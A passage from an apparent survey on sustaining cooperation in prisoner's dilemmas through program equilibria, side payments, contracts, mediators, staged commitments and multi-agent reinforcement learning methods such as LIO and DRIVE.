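The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each earns 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched earns at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium in a single round, without payments or later punishment. The idea is older than Tennenholtz's paper. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) traces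 the program to McAfee (1984), Howard (1988) and Rubinstein (1998).

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for programs. In the version given in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), an equilibrium can give the players any payoffs they could produce by choosing their moves independently, provided each gets at least what they could secure without the others' help. As in the repeated game, this includes lopsided splits as well as mutual cooperation. Two programs that defect whatever they read are also in equilibrium.

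If two people write the program slightly differently, exact matching makes both programs defect, even though both people had the same intention. Later researchers therefore looked for programs that respond to what the other program does instead of how its text is written.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász and colleagues, 2014) uses mathematical logic to construct programs that search for a proof that the other program will cooperate with them. Such a program cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. Nobody can exploit it, because it cooperates only when the other program provably cooperates too.

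Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each must first find a proof about the other. Their text shows that if a proof of mutual cooperation exists, both programs will find it and cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that a system able to prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate, so the proof exists. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, report that this also holds when the programs can only check proofs up to some length, as long as the limit is large enough. They have rebuilt the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

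In practice, a program must be simple enough for others to prove things about it. Cooper and colleagues point out that this may be impossible for a large neural network.

**Running the other program.** *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that simulates its opponent instead. With a small probability ε, it cooperates. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates without simulating, and all the others copy it.

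Oesterheld compares this program to tit-for-tat, and with the payoffs used here, the two deter defection at the same threshold. The program cooperates with probability ε even if its opponent always defects, so that opponent earns 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε on average. When ε is below 1/2, this is less than the 2 it would earn by cooperating. In the iterated game, tit-for-tat makes defection unprofitable when the continuation probability is above 1/2. In the program's one-shot game, the chance of another simulation, 1 − ε, plays the same role.

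This method has problems with three players. A program that simulates both of the others starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, which is more than one when ε is below 1/2, so the process may never end. Simulating only one of the others, chosen at random, avoids this problem but may not identify which player to punish. If player 1 sees player 2 defect in a simulation, player 2 may have defected first or may be punishing player 3 for an earlier defection.

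Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to determine how many imaginary rounds have already taken place. It then simulates every player in those rounds, giving each simulation a shortened sequence. Each simulation is at an earlier round than the one that started it, so the process ends and the program can identify who defected first. They prove that these programs can support any achievable payoffs that give each player strictly more than the payoff the others could hold them to. They also show that no simulation-based method can support all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem without shared random numbers.

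Programs that never finish are a problem for this approach. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, notes that Tennenholtz allowed only programs without loops, which always finish. Fortnow's model allows general programs but reduces a player's payoff as computation takes longer. Another option, in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), is to treat a program that never finishes as having defected.

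### A result that covers several devices

Tewolde and colleagues prove one theorem that covers mediators, contracts, repetition and reputation. If a game has finitely many players and actions, and some combination of actions gives every player more than a Nash equilibrium does, then adding any one of these four devices gives the game a subgame perfect equilibrium with those higher payoffs. For repetition and reputation, the probability that play continues must be high enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Nash equilibrium is mutual defection and the better combination is mutual cooperation.

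All four proofs adapt grim trigger. The players follow the better plan, and if anyone departs from it, they return to the original equilibrium. The proof for repetition uses ordinary grim trigger. The mediator in the proof follows the plan described above. The contract makes every player pay a large enough sum to each player who cooperates, like the side payment x.

Reputation needs a more complex rule because players change partners every round. Each player starts with a good label and loses it by defecting when all their current partners have good labels. Players cooperate if all their partners are good and defect otherwise, so punishing a bad player does not damage the punisher's own label. But to judge whether a past defection was justified, players must also know the history of the victim, of the victim's earlier partners, and so on. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation is still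 a Nash equilibrium if players see only their current partners' own records, but it may then rest on threats that players would not want to carry out.

The same weaker result holds if players remember only a limited number of rounds. Tewolde and colleagues use a memory of three rounds and a continuation probability of 0.8 in their main experiments. A player who defects on a cooperator gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in each of the next three rounds. The expected loss is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about 1.95, which is nearly twice the gain, so defecting leaves the player worse off.

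The theorem establishes only that a good equilibrium exists. Everyone defecting unconditionally is still a subgame perfect equilibrium under all four devices. With a contract, the bad outcome arises before play begins. If the contract takes effect only when both players accept it, a player who expects the other to reject it gains nothing by accepting. Once the contract is in force, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. With a mediator, mutual defection remains an equilibrium even when the mediator is available and its plan is well designed.

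Tewolde and colleagues list three familiar ways of coordinating that leave defection dominant in a single round: non-binding talk, a third party that only recommends moves, and one player's commitment to a move that the other then observes. A player who commits to cooperating unconditionally gives the other no reason to cooperate.

### What each device requires

The table compares the devices in a single round of the running example. The last column assumes that the device is already in force.

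| | What someone must observe | Needs transferable payoffs | What makes it binding | Is mutual defection still an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Side payments, x > 1** | Moves | Yes | Enforcement of the payments | No |
| **Shared earnings, s < 2/3** | Earnings | Yes | Enforcement of the transfers | No |
| **Outsider's promise** | Moves | Yes, from the outsider | The outsider's credibility | No |
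| **Mediator** | Who has delegated | No | Trust that the mediator will follow its plan | Yes |
| **Readable programs** | The programs themselves | No | Nobody can replace a program after submitting it | Yes |

The devices that rule out mutual defection all require a way to transfer payoffs. Firms can often do this with money, but Tewolde and colleagues point out that some payoffs cannot be transferred. For example, someone who gives away an object of sentimental value may lose much more than the recipient gains.

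Payments also need enforcement. Willis, Du and colleagues mention courts, concern for reputation, and smart contracts, which are programs that make a transfer automatically when a stated condition is met. Each works only if the relevant facts are available. For example, a smart contract cannot fine a defection it cannot detect, and a player who has promised to share earnings has an incentive to understate them.

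Mediators and readable programs don't require transfers, but players must give up control of their moves. A promise to run a particular program does little to support cooperation if the player can secretly run another. The programs also need enough information about each other. If a program receives none, its owner is in effect choosing a move in the one-round game, where defection is dominant. Duclaux and colleagues extend the theory to programs that receive only partial information about their opponents. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, equilibria could sustain more cooperation as programs received more information.

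## Would self-interested agents agree to change the game?

Self-interested agents do not always agree to a change that would leave all of them better off. A side payment or contract can make cooperation an equilibrium once it is in force, but the players first have to choose what to promise or sign. That choice is itself a game, and can be another prisoner's dilemma. Agreement is easier when a contract binds nobody until everyone has accepted it, or when the players commit in small steps. Even then, failing to agree usually remains an equilibrium.

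### Undercutting a promise

Suppose each player in a single round of the running example promises to pay the other 1.5 for cooperating. Both then cooperate and earn 2, but any promise above 1 would have been enough. If one player lowers their promise to 1.01, the other still cooperates, and the first player earns 2 + 1.5 − 1.01 = 2.49. The table gives a player's own payoff for each pair of promises.

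| | Other promises 1.5 | Other promises 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| **Promise 1.5** | 2 | 1.51 |
| **Promise 1.01** | 2.49 | 2 |

A player does better by making the smaller promise, whatever the other player does, so promises of 1.5 are not an equilibrium. Once both players have made those promises, however, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

In this game the undercutting does little harm, because two players who both promise 1.01 still earn 2 each. But if they can choose any amount, a player always has a reason to replace a promise above 1 with a slightly smaller one. Cooperation is then an equilibrium only if both promise exactly 1 and cooperate even though they would earn just as much by defecting.

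The problem arises because players can choose how much to promise. If they could promise only 1.5 or nothing, both would promise 1.5. A player who promises earns 2 instead of 1.5 if the other also promises, and 1.5 instead of 1 if the other does not.

Turrini (2018), in *Endogenous games with goals*, describes the same difficulty using an example in which two artificial agents each control a light switch. Agent b needs both lights on to reach its goal. Agent a needs only b's light on, and it pays 5 to turn its own light on but 4 to leave it off. If b offers to cover 3 of a's cost, a turns its light on and both reach their goals. However, a would accept anything above 1, so b has a reason to offer less. Turrini's agents also put their goals before any payment, so side payments can influence them only in choices where their goals are not at stake.

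Players can avoid undercutting by promising to pay the other player when they defect, instead of paying the other player to cooperate. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (Fligler, 2026) credits this approach to Qin (2008). Suppose each player promises to pay the other 1.5 if it defects while the other cooperates. Neither has to pay when both cooperate, so a player saves nothing by promising less. Cutting the promise below 1 only makes that player's own cooperation less reliable. If one player cuts its promise to 0.5, for example, both players cooperate half the time in the new equilibrium, and the player who made the cut averages 1.75 instead of 2.

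### Buying cooperation while defecting

Players who can attach promises to any outcome can also pay the other player to cooperate and then defect themselves. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, studied games in which all players simultaneously announce binding promises of payments of any size, and then play. They found that the outcome is not always efficient, even when contracts cost nothing and the players know all the payoffs.

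For two players, their argument depends on each player's solo payoff, which is what that player could secure if it alone could make promises. With Axelrod's payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, player A can promise to pay player B slightly more than 1 if B cooperates while A defects. B then earns slightly more than 1 by cooperating and exactly 1 by defecting, so B cooperates. A keeps almost 4, more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

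The other player cannot prevent this with promises of its own. If it has promised to pay the buyer when it cooperates and the buyer defects, the buyer must offer more for its cooperation but gets the extra money back. If it has promised to pay the buyer after mutual defection, the buyer can offer less. The buyer can also commit itself to defecting by promising to pay a ruinous sum if it cooperates.

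Each player can therefore secure almost 4 whatever the other promises. Mutual cooperation produces only 6 in total, so however the players divide it, at least one of them gets 3 or less and would do better with different promises. With these payoffs, no equilibrium in promises leads to mutual cooperation.

In general, a player can secure almost T − (P − S) in this way. This is more than R when

**T − R > P − S,**

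meaning that a player gains more by defecting on a cooperator than by defecting on a defector. The argument does not apply to every prisoner's dilemma. In the running example both gains are 1, so a player can secure no more than the 2 it gets from mutual cooperation, and promises to pay for one's own defections are an equilibrium. In the game that Proto and colleagues' students played, the gains were 2 and 13. A player there could secure 37 by buying the other's cooperation, much less than the 48 from mutual cooperation.

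Restricting players to simpler promises does not always help. Charness, Frechette and Qin (2005) studied offers that only reward the other player's cooperation, and they cite a proof by Ziss (1997) that such offers cannot produce mutual cooperation in equilibrium in certain prisoner's dilemmas. The order of offers also matters. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that two players who take turns making offers can sustain some efficient outcomes that they could not sustain with simultaneous offers.

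### Promises that a player never intends to pay

A player can also use a promise to constrain its own choices. Geffner and colleagues illustrate this with an uneven version of Chicken, again with the row player's payoff listed first.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Row goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The highest total payoff is 3, when the row player swerves and the column player goes straight. Suppose the row player promises to pay the column player 20 in that outcome. The row player would then get −19 there, worse than the −10 from a crash. Going straight is now its dominant strategy, so the column player swerves. The row player never has to pay the 20 and earns 2 instead of 1, while the column player earns 0 instead of 2.

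The outcome is even worse if the column player makes the matching promise at the same time. By promising, each player makes going straight its own dominant strategy, and both get −10. Unlimited promises can therefore leave players worse off than they would be without them, even in a game that already had an efficient equilibrium.

### Committing in small steps

Geffner and colleagues respond to this problem by limiting how much players can promise at once. In each stage, every player may promise, for each outcome, to pay the others or to destroy part of its own payoff, up to a small cap. The promises then become public and binding, and the players vote on whether to hold another stage. If anyone votes no, they play the game with all the promises made so far.

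In their main example, each of two players chooses A or B:

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

Player 2 always does better with A, so both choose A and earn 0. If both chose B, their payoffs would total 7, but both would be better off only if player 1 paid player 2 more than 3. In a single round of promises, player 1 has no reason to offer that much, because an offer of 1 is enough to make both choosing B an equilibrium. That offer raises player 2's payoff from −3 to −2, which is still worse than the 0 it earned before.

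If each promise is capped at 1, player 1 can instead promise 1 in each of six stages. The payoffs when both choose B change from (10, −3) to (9, −2), (8, −1), (7, 0), (6, 1), (5, 2) and finally (4, 3). The players then stop and both choose B. If either departs from this plan at any stage, both stop at once and choose A, which earns them 0. The cap makes this threat possible because a player who switches alone when both choose A loses 2, and no single promise of at most 1 can make switching worthwhile. Geffner and colleagues compare the process to disarmament talks, in which countries reduce their arsenals gradually so that none is exposed to a sudden attack.

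Their main theorem covers any game with finitely many players and actions. It requires a Nash equilibrium of the original game that is non-degenerate, which roughly means that small changes in the payoffs cannot destroy it. If a division of the largest possible total payoff gives every player more than this equilibrium does, then for some cap the staged game has a subgame perfect equilibrium with exactly those payoffs.

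Without this condition, the theorem can fail. In a counterexample with three actions, both players earn 5 if they choose A and 6 if they choose C. If both choose B, player 1 earns 9 and player 2 earns 2. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, but a player who switches alone to B also earns 5. Player 1 can break this tie with a tiny commitment that includes destroying some of its own payoff when both choose A. B then becomes the better choice for player 1, and player 2's best reply is also B. Player 1 now earns 9, so it has no reason to help reach the higher total of 12 from both choosing C. If both players earned 5.5 from choosing A, a small enough cap would prevent this, and they could reach 6 each.

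Mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma meets the condition, because a player who switches alone to cooperation does strictly worse. The staged procedure therefore works even with Axelrod's payoffs, where unlimited simultaneous promises fail. For example, both players can commit in each of five stages to destroy another 0.5 of their own payoff if they defect on a cooperator. After the five stages, the temptation payoff has fallen from 5 to 2.5, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. If either player departs from the plan, both defect. A player can no longer secure the other's cooperation with a promise, as before, because the promise would have to exceed 1 and the cap is 0.5.

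### Reaching the better outcome

Geffner and colleagues distinguish between an outcome that the procedure can implement, meaning that some equilibrium leads to it, and an outcome that players will reach. They say players might fail to reach an implementable outcome because the plan is too complicated to discover, because the players disagree about how to share the gains, or because the promises create new bad equilibria.

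Geffner and colleagues answer that their proofs give explicit plans, and that players could agree in advance on a default division, such as equal shares of the gain. New bad equilibria cannot be far from the original ones, because any player can end the process after the first small promises. They also think rational players tend to avoid inefficient outcomes when their incentives are aligned.

These answers are only partly convincing. A default division helps only if the players have already agreed on it, and each player will prefer a default that favours itself. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. The five stages above turn Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma into a Stag Hunt, in which the players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A player who expects the other to defect should still defect.

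The players also might not carry out the threat that enforces the plan. In the example with A and B, suppose that player 1 stops after four promises, when both choosing B would give them 6 and 1. Under the plan, both must now choose A and earn 0. But both choosing B is also an equilibrium, and it is better for both players. If player 1 expects player 2 to choose B anyway, it will stop early and keep the extra 2. Subgame perfection does not rule out threats that all the players would prefer to abandon together.

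Repeated play with payments can avoid this weakness. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments* (Baliga and Evans, 2000) proves that some equilibria survive such renegotiation if the players are patient enough and have enough wealth to transfer. Payments help because a player who breaks an agreement can compensate the others, which gives them a reason to insist on the punishment.

### Contracts that only impose losses

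Fligler proposes a contract in which a player who defects forfeits part of its payoff, which nobody else receives. In one example, two suspects each serve five years if both confess and one year if neither does. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves ten years. Before the interrogation, they agree that anyone who confesses will serve six extra years. Each suspect is then better off staying silent whatever the other does, so neither serves the extra years.

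In the running example, any loss above 1 has this effect. Nobody suffers the loss when both cooperate, so its exact size doesn't affect what the players earn then. They therefore don't need to bargain over it, and each only has to decide whether to sign.

That decision depends on when the contract takes effect. The table gives a player's payoffs both when the contract binds each player as soon as they sign and when it binds nobody until both have signed.

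| | Binds each signer: other signs | Binds each signer: other refuses | Needs both: other signs | Needs both: other refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sign** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Refuse** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the contract binds anyone who signs, even if the other player refuses, then signing amounts to cooperating and refusing to defecting, so the players face the original prisoner's dilemma. If the contract takes effect only when both sign, a player who signs risks nothing. Fligler proves that signing is then a dominant strategy and calls it strictly dominant, but that term relies on a special definition. By the usual definition, signing is only weakly dominant, and both players refusing is still an equilibrium, although a player who sees any chance that the other will sign should sign too.

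When there are more than two players, destroying the forfeited payoff can prevent bribes that would be possible if another player received it. In one of Fligler's examples, three players earn 7, 7 and 11 by cooperating. If only player 1 defects, the payoffs are 16, 5 and 3. A penalty of 10 deters player 1 from defecting alone, but if player 2 receives this money, the payoffs after a defection become 6, 15 and 3. Player 2 can then offer player 1 a bribe of 4 to defect, which makes the payoffs 10, 11 and 3. If the 10 is destroyed instead, players 1 and 2 have only 11 between them after a defection, compared with 14 when everyone cooperates, so no bribe can leave both of them better off.

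### Bargaining, enforcement and unequal power

When one player has more to gain from defecting than the other, the form of the contract determines who gets more of the benefit. Fligler gives an example in which mutual cooperation pays 7 to player 1 and 5 to player 2, and mutual defection pays them 3 and 2. Either player could earn 9 by defecting on a cooperator, a gain of 2 for player 1 and 4 for player 2. If the players reward each other's cooperation, player 1 must promise more than 4 and player 2 only more than 2. With the smallest sufficient promises, player 1 ends up with about 5 and player 2 with about 7. If they agree to penalise defection instead, they keep the original 7 and 5.

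Both players do better under either contract than under mutual defection, but player 1 prefers penalties and player 2 prefers rewards. Each might hold out for the contract it prefers, and they might end up with neither. The player with the stronger temptation to defect benefits from rewards because it needs a larger reward to cooperate.

A player who can make binding promises also has an advantage over one who cannot. In the running example, it can promise to pay the other player slightly more than 1 for cooperating, while defecting itself. It then gets almost 2, and the other player gets slightly more than the 1 from mutual defection. With Axelrod's payoffs, the player who makes the promise gets almost 4 and the other still gets slightly more than 1. The weaker player accepts because refusing would leave it slightly worse off, much like a learner facing an extortioner.

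Contracts that impose losses need enforcement, just as payments do. Fligler points out that an outside authority must be able to collect what a defector forfeits, or at least ensure that no other player keeps it. This may be difficult, because after a defection all the players would prefer to share the forfeited payoff rather than destroy it.

Enforcement also costs money. Mutual cooperation in the running example is worth 1 more to each player than mutual defection. If enforcing a contract costs 1.5 a round, both players gain by splitting the cost, but neither would pay it alone. They therefore have to agree on how to share the cost before there is anyone to enforce that agreement.

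### Players who set the behaviour of AI agents

People may also be able to change a game by setting the behaviour of AI agents in it. In *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, Hintze and Adami (2024) used an evolutionary simulation to study how selfish players would use this power. Groups of five played a public goods game with a multiplier of r. Each contribution of 1 returns r/5 to every member, so a selfish player contributes only if r is at least 5.

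The simulation had 1,024 players, each with a probability of contributing. Over 10,000 generations, players with higher scores left more descendants, with occasional random changes. AI agents replaced a fraction ρ of each player's four neighbours, and Hintze and Adami compared three rules for them.

When the agents always contributed, the players still didn't contribute until r reached about 5. When each player could set how often the agents around it contributed, players evolved to make the agents contribute and to defect themselves when r was below that same threshold. The agents paid for their own contributions, so each one gave the player r/5 at no cost to the player. Hintze and Adami compare this to a driver who programs other cars to give way.

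*Michigan State University's Study asks*, a summary for general readers, reports that player control made the situation worse. But in the paper, the threshold for players stayed the same, and total contributions rose because the agents contributed.

The agents changed the players' behaviour only when they copied the player at the centre of the group. A player who contributes then brings in another 4ρ contributions on average, so contributing is worthwhile when

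**r ≥ 5/(1 + 4ρ).**

If agents replace half of the neighbours, the threshold falls from 5 to 5/3. If they replace all of them, it falls to 1, and the dilemma disappears.

Hintze and Adami imposed one rule on everyone at a time, so they did not test which rule players would choose. Their payoffs suggest that this choice would be a prisoner's dilemma too. Suppose r = 3 and each player has two agents and two other players as neighbours. Players whose agents copy them contribute, while players who control their agents defect and make the agents contribute. A player's payoffs are then:

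| | Other players' agents copy them | Other players control their agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Own agents copy** | 2 | 0.8 |
| **Control own agents** | 2.4 | 1.2 |

Each player does better by keeping control of its agents, but all would earn more if they all gave it up. Selfish players would therefore adopt the copying rule only if a binding agreement or a regulator required it. The model assumes that agents copy players without error and that simulated selection reasonably approximates how people learn.

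The result depends on the agents paying for their own contributions. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports an experiment in which people could delegate their own moves to an artificial agent. Groups that did so cooperated more and succeeded more often, though the benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents. People who delegate this way choose their own contributions in advance, so they cannot pass the cost of cooperating to someone else's agent.

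## Do reinforcement learners learn to use payments, contracts and mediators?

Reinforcement learners can learn to pay each other for cooperating, but an ordinary learner rarely works out how. In the experiments that succeed, researchers supply the means of payment or the form of the contract, and they often make payments cost the payer almost nothing or fix the rule that sets them. The agents learn how to play under the new incentives, and in some cases whom to pay and how much.

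### Why learners leave gifts unused

*Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) introduced the simplest device, an extra action that lets each agent give some reward to another. The agents had to learn when to use it. According to *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), gifting improves cooperation during certain phases of training.

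Unlike a binding promise, a gift does not depend on what the recipient does. In a single round, a player who gives away 1.5 ends up 1.5 worse off than if it had made the same move without giving, whatever the other player does, so a selfish player never gives in equilibrium. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) also criticises gifting because it cannot change a game's Nash equilibria.

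A gift can still be worthwhile if the recipient is learning. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a game called Escape Room, in which two agents start between a lever and a door. An agent that goes to the door earns a reward of 10 if the other pulls the lever, but the agent that pulls the lever loses 1. If the agent at the door gives the other 2 for pulling the lever, they end up with 8 and 1.

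In Yang and colleagues' example, the first agent sees the other's move before it decides whether to pay. Within that episode, the payment's only effect on the first agent is to reduce its reward by 2. The benefit comes many episodes later, once the second agent has learned that pulling the lever earns it a reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with rewards from the same episode, so the first agent learns to stop paying. Meulemans and colleagues showed that a shaper that punishes defection faces the same problem.

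Yang and colleagues tested this in a version of Escape Room where only one agent can use the door and the other is a naive learner that can only pull the lever. They compared four kinds of payer:

- A policy-gradient learner with an extra action for giving reward never got the other agent to cooperate.
- A LOLA learner with the same extra action succeeded in 2 of 20 runs.
- A learner that kept its policy fixed over many episodes, and judged it by the results at the end, improved slowly.
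- Yang and colleagues' own method, LIO, quickly came close to the best possible total of 9.

This comparison is useful evidence about foresight because the payers differ mainly in how they account for the other agent's later learning, and the one that accounts for it most directly does best. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of intelligence, because Yang and colleagues did not vary the agents' general capacity while keeping the learning method the same.

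### How LIO learns what to pay for

A LIO agent has an ordinary policy, which chooses moves, and a payment function, which it trains separately. The payment function is a neural network that takes in the agent's observation and the other agents' moves and outputs a payment to each of those agents.

Let θⱼ be the parameters of recipient j's policy, ηᵢ the parameters of agent i's payment function, and pᵢⱼ the payment from i to j. The recipient takes a step of size β to increase the sum of its own reward rⱼ and all the payments it receives:

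θⱼ′ = θⱼ + β∇ⱼ E[Σₜ γᵗ(rⱼ + Σᵢ pᵢⱼ)].

The agents then play again with their updated policies. Agent i adjusts its payment function to maximise

**E′[Σₜ γᵗrᵢ] − αE[Σₜ γᵗΣⱼ pᵢⱼ],**

where E′ is the average over play after the update and E is the average over play before it. The first term is agent i's own reward from the game, without any payments it receives. The second is the cost of its payments, multiplied by a weight α.

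Agent i can differentiate the first term because agent j's new policy θⱼ′ depends on the payments j received. Baumann and colleagues' outside planner uses a similar calculation, but here each agent acts as a planner for its own benefit.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Yang and colleagues use the running payoffs minus 3, so their results translate directly. Suppose an agent pays the other x for cooperating and y for defecting. In a version without memory, the recipient's probability of cooperating changes in proportion to

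x − y − 1,

because defecting always earns 1 more in the game itself. The payer, meanwhile, earns 2 more when the other cooperates, whatever its own move. It therefore keeps raising x and lowering y, and once the difference exceeds 1, cooperating is better for the recipient. Yang and colleagues use this argument to prove that two LIO agents with exact gradients reach mutual cooperation. Neither agent needs to retaliate or to care about later rounds.

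In the experiments, the agents saw the previous round's moves and estimated their gradients from play. Over 20 runs, pairs of LIO agents came close to full cooperation, with a combined payoff near 4 per round on the scale used throughout. When a LIO agent met a naive learner, the naive learner cooperated and the LIO agent defected, giving a combined payoff near 3. Jackson and Wilkie describe this strategy, in which a player pays the other to cooperate and then defects.

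The agents learned which moves to pay for and how much to pay. But Yang and colleagues gave them a way to pay, a maximum payment large enough to make cooperation worthwhile, and full knowledge of the other agent's parameters. In another version they tested, each agent estimated the other's policy from its moves. This version solved Escape Room more slowly, and each agent still needed to know the other's observations and rewards.

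### Payments that cost almost nothing

The convergence proof leaves out the cost of payments, and the prisoner's dilemma experiments set the weight on that cost, α, to 0, so the recipient gained from each payment but the payer lost nothing. This made the payments more like outside subsidies than side payments. The experiments therefore don't test whether a selfish agent would spend its own reward to encourage cooperation.

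Charging the full cost would probably stop the agents from paying at all. Suppose the recipient cooperates half the time, and that its probability of cooperating rises by b after one update for each extra point it earns by cooperating. Raising the payment by a small amount ε earns the payer an extra 2bε per round after the update. It costs αε/2, because the payer has to pay in half of the rounds. The payer therefore raises its payment from zero only when

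**b > α/4.**

With the full cost, α = 1, one point of payment would have to raise the recipient's probability of cooperating by more than 25 percentage points in one update. Learning steps are normally far smaller. Yet paying would be worthwhile in the long run, because a lasting payment just above 1 eventually secures cooperation worth 2 to the payer. LIO leaves out this later gain because it calculates the effect of only one update.

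Yang and colleagues observed this problem. Early in training, the cost pushed payments towards zero before either agent could learn what the payments achieved. With no cost, agents could keep making pointless payments. Weighting the cost by 0.001 or 0.0001 worked well. In Escape Room the weight was 1, but the agents learned about the cost at a tenth of the rate they learned about the benefits. Yang and colleagues suggest that future agents could look ahead over several of the recipient's updates.

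A payer can also take advantage of a recipient that has stopped exploring. In the version of Escape Room with one possible winner, the naive learner's average reward ended up below zero because the payments did not always make up for the penalty for pulling the lever. Staying put would have earned it 0, but by then it seldom tried anything other than pulling the lever. LIO recipients also cannot refuse a payment, and Yang and colleagues say it is still an open question how to prevent an agent from using payments to exploit others.

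### Dividing the work in Cleanup

Cleanup is a harder test because agents have to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to. Two agents share a grid with a river and an orchard. Collecting an apple earns 1 point, but apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in the river, and eventually stop growing. An agent can clear waste only by going to the river, where there are no apples, so cleaning mostly benefits the other agent.

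In pairs of LIO agents, one stayed at the river and cleaned while the other collected almost all the apples and paid the cleaner. Their combined reward came close to that of a single central learner trained to maximise the total. Ordinary learners and agents with inequity aversion (a built-in dislike of earning more or less than others) also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples. These results held on both a small and a larger map, over five runs each.

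Yang and colleagues examined what an apple collector had learned to pay for by testing its payments to three scripted agents. One cleaned the river, one fired its cleaning beam but missed the waste, and one just moved around. At several points in training, the collector paid much more for successful cleaning than for a miss. Later it paid for misses too, probably because its real partner no longer missed and the collector had forgotten the difference. Around episode 30,000, one cleaner temporarily stopped cleaning, which Yang and colleagues attribute to payments for the wrong actions.

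The researchers made the problem easier. The agents could see the whole map and could not attack each other. The payment function received a direct signal of who had used the cleaning beam, so it did not have to learn which of the many possible actions might deserve payment. The agents discovered a useful division of labour, but their payments were almost free. The cost weight was 0.0001, so a payment of 2 cost the payer only 0.0002, while an apple was worth 1.

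The computation LIO needs to calculate payments grows only in proportion to the number of agents, and LIO also worked in a five-player Escape Room where three agents had to pull the lever. It is less clear whether LIO would work in a large group with limited vision, because each payer needs to observe everyone's moves.

### When rewards change during training

A payment that is large enough to encourage cooperation may become too small if the payoffs change. If every payoff in the running example increases tenfold, the gain from defecting rises from 1 to 10, and a payment of 1.5 no longer makes cooperation worthwhile. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, DRIVE, that adjusts payments automatically.

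DRIVE works in three steps:

1. An agent whose latest reward is at least as good as it expected reports that reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts the reported reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference.
3. The first agent adds the lowest reply to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply that it sent.

When one player repeatedly defects on a cooperator, the defector reports 3, and the cooperator, whose average is 0, replies with 0 − 3 = −3. The defector's reward falls to 0 and the cooperator's rises to 3, so they have swapped payoffs. Rewards don't change when both make the same move. Against a cooperator, cooperating now earns 2 and defecting earns 0. Against a defector, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 1. Altmann and colleagues prove that this swap makes cooperation dominant in any prisoner's dilemma.

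The proof assumes that the players' averages have settled, but the method also helps at the start of training. When two players move at random, each averages 1.5. A defector that reports 3 then receives a reply of −1.5, which leaves both players with 1.5. This is equivalent to a side payment of 1.5 for cooperating, so cooperation earns 0.5 more than defection whatever the other player does. A naive learner can discover this from its immediate rewards, without waiting for another agent to learn to reciprocate.

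DRIVE agents learn only how to play. The researchers chose who pays, when and how much, so the agents do not learn to change the game in the way LIO agents do.

### How DRIVE compares with earlier methods

Altmann and colleagues compared DRIVE with LIO, inequity aversion and a method called MATE, in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. They also included published results for LOLA and a later variant, POLA. They ran each method 20 times in the prisoner's dilemma, in Coin Games with two and four agents, and in a version of Harvest with 12 agents that could see only the 7 × 7 area around them.

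When rewards did not change, DRIVE had no clear overall advantage. It was among the more cooperative methods in the prisoner's dilemma. DRIVE and MATE did best in the other games, with DRIVE slightly ahead in the four-player Coin Game and MATE slightly ahead in Harvest. In the two-player Coin Game, LIO agents were less likely than POLA agents to collect only coins of their own colour.

The researchers then changed the size of the rewards during training in four ways. Rewards grew steadily to five times their original size, shrank to about 2% of it, rose in steps from ten times the original size, or rose and fell in waves. DRIVE's results hardly changed under the first three. Under the fourth, cooperation dipped whenever rewards came close to zero, because all payoffs were then nearly equal, but it soon recovered.

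The other payment methods did much worse. MATE held up only in Harvest with steadily growing rewards, and was sometimes less cooperative than naive learning. LIO held up only in the four-player Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma and the two-player Coin Game, DRIVE was the only payment method that did better than naive learning, LOLA and POLA. Changes in scale do not affect the last three, because they rescale their returns in every training period.

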